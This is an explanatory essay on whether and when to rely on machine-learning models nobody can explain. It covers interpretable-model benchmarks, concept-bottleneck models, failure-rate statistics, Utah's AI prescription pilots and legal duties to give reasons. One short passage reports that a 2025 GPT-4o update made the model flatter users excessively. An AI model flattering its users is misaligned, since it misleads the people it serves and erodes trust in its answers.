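In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses noise to explain where her argument stops applying. Labels in computer vision have almost no noise, because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. She accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language. She contrasts this with a project to predict manhole fires in New York from trouble tickets and electrical records, some more than a century old. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and engineers could read the regression and point out faults in the data.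 She thinks correcting those faults improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm could have.

The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for readable models. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different algorithms for fitting additive models can produce equally accurate models that contradict each other. One model's curve might rise where another's is flat. Each model is a complete explanation of its own predictions but is not necessarily right about the world. The paper also found that models using very few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly.

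### How large the gap is on tables of data

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 compare several kinds of model on hundreds of tables. The readable model that usually does best is the *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM. It computes a score

b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. An algorithm learns each f, and a person can look at it as a graph. *Boosted trees*, such as those built by the program CatBoost, add up hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A single small tree is readable, but the sum isn't. *Tabular foundation models* are neural networks that have already trained on a great many other tables. A user supplies labelled rows from a new table together with the row to predict, and the network answers without further training.

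Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested all of these on four collections of classification tables. These are average percentages of correct answers, with the number of tables in brackets:

| Model | Readable? | CC-18 (69) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
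| EBM | yes | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| RealMLP, a neural network trained on each table | no | 84.6 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| CatBoost | no | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TabICLv2, a foundation model | no | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The EBM is within a point of CatBoost on three of the collections and two points behind on the fourth. It beats the ordinary neural network on two of the four. Logistic regression is four to eight points behind the EBM. This supports Rudin's suggestion that people see a large trade-off partly because they take linear models as their example of a readable model.

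The foundation model now leads the EBM by an average of about 3.5 points across all 386 tables, or 35 fewer mistakes in every 1,000 predictions. Foundation models also lead boosted trees in other comparisons. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average lead of 2.6 points on 49 classification tables, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 4.7. Rudin's 2025 claim that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems now looks too strong for tables in general, though these averages don't separate noisy tables from clean ones.

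The gap is wider when the task is to predict a number instead of a category. Eisenberg and colleagues measured typical error as a fraction of the outcome's spread on 119 tables with numeric outcomes. It was 0.60 for the EBM, 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.48 for the foundation model TabICLv2, so the EBM's error was about 25% larger than TabICLv2's.

These tests used at most 1,600 training rows per table. TabArena, a public benchmark whose tables have up to about 100,000 rows, gives models more to learn from. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes its 51 datasets as a selection from 1,053 candidates. TabArena ranks models by Elo, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten comparisons for every one lost. The standings of November 2026 appear in *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of the foundation models:

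| Model, best version | Elo, all 51 tables | Average percentage by which the best method's error is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 988 | 34% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 21% |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 17% |
| Kumo-Tabular, the leading foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |

By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 70% of tables, and Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. Elo counts only which method wins, so it makes the difference look larger than it is. The last column better shows the size of the difference. If the EBM is wrong 10% of the time on a typical table, the best method would be wrong about 8% of the time. Here too, the EBM does worse at predicting numbers, where it is 371 Elo points behind CatBoost, compared with 98 for categories.

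Foundation models took the lead only recently. On the June 2025 leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025), a tuned neural network ranked first, only 37 points ahead of LightGBM, another boosted-tree program. By November 2026, LightGBM was more than 500 points behind the leader. But a high average doesn't guarantee the best result on a particular table. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), boosted trees scored 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.792 on eICU, two large collections of intensive-care records, while the foundation model TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759.

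No single interpretable model is best for every dataset. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently the strongest at predicting numbers. For predicting categories, the ranking of methods varied by dataset, and no property of the data reliably indicated which method would do best. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

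Eisenberg and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. For each new case, their method uses a foundation model to find similar training cases, then fits a weighted sum to the foundation model's predictions for them. The weighted sum makes the final prediction, so a person can see how much each feature contributed to it. On average, the method is only 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2. However, the person can't see why the foundation model considered those cases similar, and a feature with a weight of zero may still have influenced which cases it chose.

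### Images, speech, language and proteins

A scoring table needs features that are meaningful on their own. A hospital's table can give two points for "over 75", but no number of points makes sense for the brightness of the 4,000th pixel in a photograph, because that pixel may be part of a cat in one picture and part of the sky in another. A recording of speech is a list of thousands of air-pressure readings per second, and a protein is a chain of amino acids whose shape depends on how distant parts of the chain attract and repel each other. In each case, most of the work is turning the raw input into meaningful features. Neural networks learn to do this from data, and nobody has written readable rules that do it nearly as well. A chatbot also has to write a reply, while a scoring table produces only a score or a yes-or-no answer.

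Rudin argues that even in computer vision, designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. In one approach, a network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training images, so it can show which parts it matched. But a deep network still determines what counts as a match.

A *concept-bottleneck model* goes further by forcing all the information through features that people have named. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the prediction into two stages:

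photograph → concepts → answer.

To identify birds, a bottleneck model first uses a deep network to estimate 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A simple second stage then chooses one of 200 species from those attributes alone. An ordinary network misidentified about 18% of the birds. The bottleneck model misidentified about 20% when its two stages were trained together and 24% when they were trained separately. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck model was as accurate as an ordinary network, and perhaps slightly more so.

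The main advantage is that a person can correct the model. If it misses a bone spur, a doctor can change that concept, and the grade changes accordingly. The main drawback is that people have to label every concept in the training pictures, which requires knowing in advance which concepts matter. The first stage is also still a deep network that nobody can interpret. Other researchers later found that its concept scores can carry extra information. For example, a score of 0.63 for "red wing" rather than 0.61 may encode something unrelated to wings that the second stage uses. If so, the model's answer depends on more than the concepts it displays.

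### Do readable models help people catch errors?

If a readable model is less accurate, its advocates can reply that people will notice and correct its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in randomised experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The models all made the same predictions, but differed in how many features they used and in whether participants could see how they worked.

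People who saw a clear model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its advice when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because the display showed them too much information. Similarly, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) reports that two leading methods for explaining image classifiers did not help people discover a model's biases significantly better than a simple baseline that used only the model's outputs.

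These results are consistent with the pneumonia case, where doctors who knew the subject examined the model before anyone used it. In the experiments, ordinary people judged one prediction after another. Together, the case and the experiments suggest that the benefit of a readable model comes mostly from experts inspecting and repairing it in advance. Busy hospital staff may not catch its errors case by case.

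### When the trade-off is real

Readable models lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives this as the main weakness of additive models. Suppose a patient recovers if they take exactly one of two drugs, because neither drug is too little and both together are toxic. An additive model gives a₀ or a₁ points for not taking or taking the first drug, and b₀ or b₁ for the second. It predicts recovery when the total is above some threshold. But

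(a₀ + b₀) + (a₁ + b₁) = (a₀ + b₁) + (a₁ + b₀),

so the two totals on the left can't both be below the threshold while the two on the right are both above it. No choice of points works, however much data there is. A term for the pair of drugs solves the problem and is still easy to read. If the outcome depended on ten features in this way, the model would need a table with 1,024 entries.

The trade-off is therefore large when individual raw inputs mean little, the answer depends on many of them jointly, and the inputs nearly determine the answer, so that a better model's advantage isn't lost in noise. Photographs, speech, language and protein structure meet all three conditions. The trade-off is small, and sometimes absent, when the columns of a table are already meaningful and the outcome depends largely on chance, as with re-arrest or loan repayment. Many tables fall between these extremes,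 and the best opaque models have increased their lead on them since 2025. A few percentage points may matter a great deal in screening a million people for cancer but hardly at all in sorting customer complaints. No theorem predicts the size of the gap for a particular table, so finding it requires fitting both kinds of model and comparing them on data from the place where they will be used.

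## What can justify relying on a model that nobody can explain?

If the comparison favours a model that nobody can explain, someone still has to decide whether to rely on it. The usual justification is that the model has worked well in tests. This can be enough when mistakes do little harm and the model is still used on the kinds of cases it was tested on. But testing can't feasibly establish the very low failure rates that some uses require, and a good test record doesn't give people the reasons for decisions about their own cases.

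### A debate in 2017

In December 2017, the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) held a debate on whether interpretability is necessary. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard of Microsoft argued that it is. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University argued that it isn't.

LeCun's main argument was that testing is what matters in the end. According to a reader's comment on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), he compared AI models to medicines, which researchers test in stages, starting with animals. He pointed out that people took aspirin before 1970 without anyone knowing how it worked.

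Caruana thought that people can find some faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results. His example was the misleading rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia, which researchers had noticed in a readable model. Nautilus quotes Caruana and colleagues as writing that their neural network had certainly learned the same thing, although nobody could see it there. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

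An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the asthma error, but the researchers could have found it without looking inside the network. They could have changed only the asthma entry in each patient's record and checked whether the predicted risk went down. However, someone would have had to think of this test and know that asthma is dangerous. A record with 50 yes-or-no entries needs only 50 such checks, but there are 1,225 pairs of entries and 19,600 sets of three that might interact. With a readable model, people can see the effects without having to guess which ones to look for.

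LeCun made a broader argument at the same conference, after Ali Rahimi of Google compared machine learning to alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that Rahimi wanted systems that govern healthcare and might influence elections to rest on rigorous, verifiable knowledge. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. Steam engines, for example, came before thermodynamics. This shows that a machine can be useful before anyone understands it, but not that it is safe, since exploding steam boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century.

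A more recent case partly supports LeCun. In 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. Potts notes that people detected the problem from the model's behaviour, and that OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody had to find the circuit behind it. But OpenAI had already released the update by then, because its own tests had failed to stop the problem.

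### Justification without insight

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know every element of the process that bears on whether its result is justified. Others still use this definition. A process is *essentially* opaque if people, given their limitations, could never know all of those elements. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check.

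By this definition, a neural network can be opaque even to someone who has a record of every weight, because that person may not know how any of the weights help make the answer correct. Opacity also depends on the person and the time, so research can reduce it. Nobody has shown that large networks are essentially opaque.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that people can be justified in believing the results of a simulation even if it is essentially opaque. They build on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who knows nothing about optics or the brain is still justified in believing that there is a table in front of them. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

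- Programmers have checked that it solves its equations correctly, and scientists have compared its results with measurements.
- The results stay much the same when someone varies the model's assumptions.
- Similar methods have a record of success.
- Experts have built and assessed it.

These checks apply only partly to neural networks. A weather simulation solves known equations of physics, so a programmer can check whether it solves them correctly. A network trained to diagnose pneumonia has no such equations, so it can only be compared with measurements. Agreement between several networks is also weak evidence if they all learned from the same data. In the pneumonia case, every model could have made the same error about asthma.

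Another difficulty is that a process is reliable only under certain conditions. Eyesight is much less reliable in fog than in daylight, but people can usually tell when it is foggy. The users of an opaque model may have no such warning. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same hospitals but 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which of the hospitals an image came from. Since pneumonia was far more common in one of them, recognising the hospital would have raised the score without improving diagnosis. Rudin told Quanta Magazine (2023) that in healthcare one needs to know whether a model even applies to the patient.

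A success rate can also mislead if people don't know which cases it comes from. Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, discusses a question that supporters of opaque models like to ask. Would you rather have an operation from a machine with a 90% success rate or a doctor with an 80% success rate? Mayo replies that the most difficult patients may have gone to the doctor. These invented figures show how much difference that could make:

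| | Success in easy operations | Success in hard operations | Share of operations that are easy | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 98% | 74% | 25% | 80% |
| Machine | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The doctor is the better choice for every patient here, although the machine has the better record.

### The comparison with medicines

The bioethicist Alex John London (2019) developed the comparison with medicines in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although why it works is still uncertain. London argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain it. He calls a general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless a less accurate model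 brings some benefit that makes up for its mistakes.

Medicine also gives a good reason to distrust untested explanations. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The reasoning seemed sound, because irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death and the drugs did suppress them. But in a randomised trial of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

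Several medical researchers therefore want clinical trials of AI rather than explanations. Error Statistics quotes Babic and colleagues, who want regulators to ask how a system performs with its intended users, at least for riskier devices. This is a stricter demand than accuracy, because an accurate prediction helps a patient only if the doctor believes it and responds well. A trial measures the patient's health after the doctor has responded.

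However, a long record of success does not rule out rare dangers. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease. The link went unnoticed because the disease was so rare and few people had reason to suspect aspirin. Conditions also change faster for a diagnostic model than for a drug. Aspirin tablets and human bodies change little from year to year, but a hospital can replace its scanners or start receiving a different group of patients within a week. And if the developer updates the model, a trial of the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

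A model that people can read still needs to be tested. Mayo recalls a model from Duke University that predicted which chemotherapy would suit each breast-cancer patient. She doesn't think it was a black box, but the university used it on patients before anyone had properly validated it, and it turned out to rest on serious errors. Mayo supports clinical trials where they are feasible. She points out that interpretable models don't necessarily have known error rates, and that machine learning usually assumes, without testing, that new cases will resemble the old ones.

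### Interpretability as a means

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that interpretability is the wrong goal, because people want it for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, that they can often achieve in other ways. For example, a bank can check whether its model discriminates against women by comparing the model's decisions and errors for men and women and by examining the training data, without knowing what the model's parts compute.

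Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already complained that researchers give different and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretability, and often don't say what they mean by it. But he also offered a reason that many of them share. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes his view that people want interpretability when a model's test performance doesn't reflect the harm it could do in use. If so, one remedy is to test for that harm directly, as Krishnan suggests. This works for harms that someone has thought of and can measure, but less well for surprises, such as asthma appearing to protect people from pneumonia.

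Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, thinks the main obstacle to understanding the world through an opaque model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about. There is plenty of independent evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can contribute to medical understanding even if nobody knows how it works. But a network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces explains very little, because there isn't good evidence that facial appearance and sexual orientation are related in the way its makers proposed. The network might be using make-up or camera angles.

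The pneumonia case fits Sullivan's account well. The data showed who died under the treatment hospitals were giving, but the decision about whom to send home depended on who would die without it. Someone who understood every weight in the network would still have needed to know how hospitals treat asthma to see this difference. But the researchers only asked about hospital treatment because a readable rule showed them that the model was using asthma. An explanation of the model can show where evidence about the world is missing, though it can't supply that evidence.

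### What a clean test record proves

*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2017 NIPS symposium, gave self-driving cars as an example in which opaque models are not enough. It said that making the cars safe requires methods of understanding "their rare but costly mistakes". Because these mistakes are rare, a test may not contain any.

Suppose a model has a failure rate p and we test it on n independent cases. The chance that it makes no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, we set this chance to 5%:

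(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3/n an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

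Now suppose that a use requires a failure rate of at most one in a million, and the model has handled 10,000 test cases without a mistake. That result supports an upper limit of 1 in 3,300 on the failure rate, so it is consistent with as many as 300 failures in a million cases. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times the allowed rate, would still have a 37% chance of passing the same test.

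Three million cases without a failure would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, but a good model may not pass this test. A model with a true failure rate of one in a million would have only a 5% chance of passing, and it would need a rate of about one in 58 million to have a 95% chance. Allowing one failure makes the test easier to pass but requires about 4.7 million cases. Someone also has to know the right answer in every case, which is expensive if a doctor has to provide it.

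The formula assumes that the cases are independent. A test set might contain 10,000 photographs, 100 of each of 100 patients. A model that works on one photograph of a patient will probably work on the others too. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only 100 independent cases, and the upper limit is 3%.

### When conditions change

All these limits apply only to cases like those in the test. Suppose that one photograph in a million is slightly blurred, and a model fails on half of the blurred ones and none of the others. Its failure rate is one in two million, which meets the requirement. If the hospital then buys a new camera that blurs one photograph in 100, the same model will fail on one in 200, which is 5,000 times the permitted rate. Three million test cases from the old camera would have contained about three blurred photographs and might well have produced no failures.

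If a share d of the cases are of a new kind, the failure rate can rise by as much as d. To guarantee a rate of one in a million from the old tests alone, the tester would have to know that almost no cases are new. This is hard to establish, because the tester has to know which differences affect the model's output. A person might not notice a faint blur or a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray.

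The strongest practical argument for knowing a network's mechanism is that it can help predict failures in conditions nobody has tested. Potts thinks that an AI researcher who sees no need for theories is like a structural engineer who sees no need for models of wind. An engineer with such a model can calculate whether a bridge would survive a storm stronger than any on record. If doctors knew that a network relied on sharp edges, they could predict that a blurry camera would cause trouble. ARC hopes to estimate rare failures from a network's structure, and the stability proofs for adaptive controllers cover untested states, provided that their equations are right. Neither such estimates nor such proofs are available yet for large networks.

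Some partial remedies don't require an explanation. Engineers can collect difficult cases, test the model at new sites before using it there, and monitor its inputs for changes. Each reduces the risk from changes that someone has anticipated or can detect.

### Checking the answers instead

People don't need to trust a model if they can check each of its answers. Rudin told AIhub in August 2026 that opaque models are generally fine when mistakes don't matter much, as in advertising, and can be enough when a person can correct or verify the output afterwards. The computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an extreme example of verifying the output. The proof is correct whether or not anyone understands the model that found it, because the program that checked it doesn't depend on the model.

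Most decisions have no such checker. A doctor can review a prescription, but the review takes time and can be wrong. Reviewing every prescription also removes much of the benefit of using AI. Utah is testing a compromise that reduces checking as the record of success grows.

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI system can issue first prescriptions for acne. The patient answers questions about their medical history and photographs their face, and the app calculates a score for how severe the acne is. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that it can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and that it refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. As the company describes the process in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), there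 are three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed on to a person.

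The system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with the doctors 95% of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. The state's contract with the company, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months and states that the permission is not an endorsement. Under the contract, the company cannot disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause, so it has a financial reason to find mistakes early.

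None of these conditions requires anyone to explain how the system reaches its decisions. The evidence they provide is useful but modest. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the upper limit on the rate of such events is 0.6%. Doctors will also have approved the first 100 prescriptions in advance, so those patients' results are partly a test of the doctors. A system that agrees with doctors only 90% of the time has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100 by luck. Reviewing a prescription that the system has already written may also make doctors more likely to agree than if they had started from scratch.

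The last stage would be slow to reveal a rare mistake that causes no obvious side effect. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and got one wrong, the 10% sample would have a one-in-ten chance of including it, so a doctor would take ten months on average to see such a case.

The pilot is reasonable mainly because of the task chosen for it. An unsuitable acne cream can irritate the skin, but it is unlikely to kill anyone, and the patient can stop using it. The tests therefore don't need to establish a failure rate as low as one in a million. The same evidence would be far too weak for a system that prescribes heart drugs.

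Other Utah pilots have met more resistance. Since January 2026, a system made by Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In April, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Sunil reports that some experts accept AI prescribing in principle but want standards comparable to those for human doctors, who go through years of education and exams.

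The state sets a higher bar for Legion, a company whose system renews prescriptions and must pass patients to a clinician if it detects signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. The system must agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. The state also has independent clinicians judge whether a proposal makes medical sense before approving it, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Their review adds some of the background evidence that Sullivan considers important.

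### When a correct answer is not enough

Scientists sometimes want understanding for its own sake. Mario Krenn, who works on AI methods for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

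AI models can already do a large part of physicists' work. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) describes a set of problems that physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. People could understand these answers because they had already solved the problems, but Krenn worries about what will happen when nobody can understand a model's answers.

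Reliabilism doesn't help much with this worry. Physicists could be justified in believing an unexplained formula that has passed every experimental test, and engineers could build things with it. But they would not know why it holds or how it relates to the rest of physics. Krenn thinks, however, that new tools, possibly also based on AI, could break such solutions down into manageable pieces.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried teaching people concepts that a neural network has learned. She had chess grandmasters solve puzzles based on concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, and they got better at the puzzles. Their comments suggested that they had understood some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is hard to say how completely. Physics has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and a physicist who could use a method but not explain it to colleagues would probably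 not be satisfied.

### Reasons for the people affected

People who are subject to a decision also want more than a reliable process. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped English students from sitting their final school exams, the authorities set grades using an algorithm that took account of each school's past results. A good student at a school with poor results could get a lower grade because of how other people had performed. Mayo quotes a student who complained that their own efforts to overcome adversity didn't count, because nobody expected someone of their background to do well. Showing that the algorithm was accurate on average would not have answered this complaint.

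Reasons allow people to correct false information, to object to an unfair rule and to find out what they could do differently. They don't need to know how every part of the model works for any of this. The law in several places therefore requires reasons for individual decisions, while safety rules usually ask for evidence that a system works:

| Requirement | Explanation | Evidence of reliability |
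|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | yes | yes |
| EU Court of Justice, 2025 ruling on credit scoring | yes | no |
| US notices to people refused credit | yes | only in some cases |
| European guidance on learned components in aircraft | yes | yes |

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems for uses such as credit scoring and hiring as high-risk. Their makers must ensure the systems are appropriately accurate and robust, and must tell the organisations that use them how accurate they are and what could reduce that accuracy. They must also make the systems transparent enough for those organisations to interpret the output. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't require anyone to explain what happens inside a network. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start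 in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as these.

The credit-scoring case began when an Austrian mobile-phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. Under EU data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had actually been used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, so a list of weights, although complete, is not an explanation in law. The court suggested that it could be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

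An opaque model can meet that standard. The company could rerun the model with a higher income and report that the customer would have been accepted if she had earned €200 more a month. This would be true even if nobody knew how the model worked. But there may be many such statements, and the company can choose which to report. If a lower age or a different postcode would also have changed the result, the statement about income would leave out something the customer might want to challenge.

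A US rule requires a lender who refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons, or tell them that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders, wrote in 2022 that a lender can't avoid this duty by using an algorithm too complex for it to identify the reasons. According to the official commentary on the rule, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. With a scoring table, the lender can read off which answers lost the applicant the most points. With a neural network, it has to estimate how much each answer contributed, and different methods can give different reasons. The rule requires evidence of reliability only in certain cases. For example, a scoring system that considers an applicant's age must be "demonstrably and statistically sound".

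The credit rules don't limit how often a model may be wrong. Rudin's proposed burden of proof would require a seller to show that no interpretable model is as accurate.

Aviation has some of the strictest reliability standards. On large passenger aircraft, a failure that would cause a crash must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers have therefore never relied on testing alone, and they also trace every line of ordinary software back to a written requirement. They can't do this for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

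The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed a substitute in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist pilots or work with them. The developer has to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and provide evidence that the network performs well on new data from the same conditions. During flight, the system has to monitor whether its inputs are still within those conditions. The agency also asks for explanations suited to the reader. Engineers and investigators need enough information to analyse a failure, while a pilot needs to know quickly whether to follow a suggestion.

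Engineers can also limit what a learned component can do. In an aircraft, a simple program can monitor speed, height and angle, and switch to a conventional controller if any approaches a dangerous value. The safety argument then depends mostly on the program and the conventional controller, which people can read and verify in the usual way. This works only if someone can describe the dangerous states in advance and the backup can take over in time. Both are feasible for an aircraft about to stall, but not for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.
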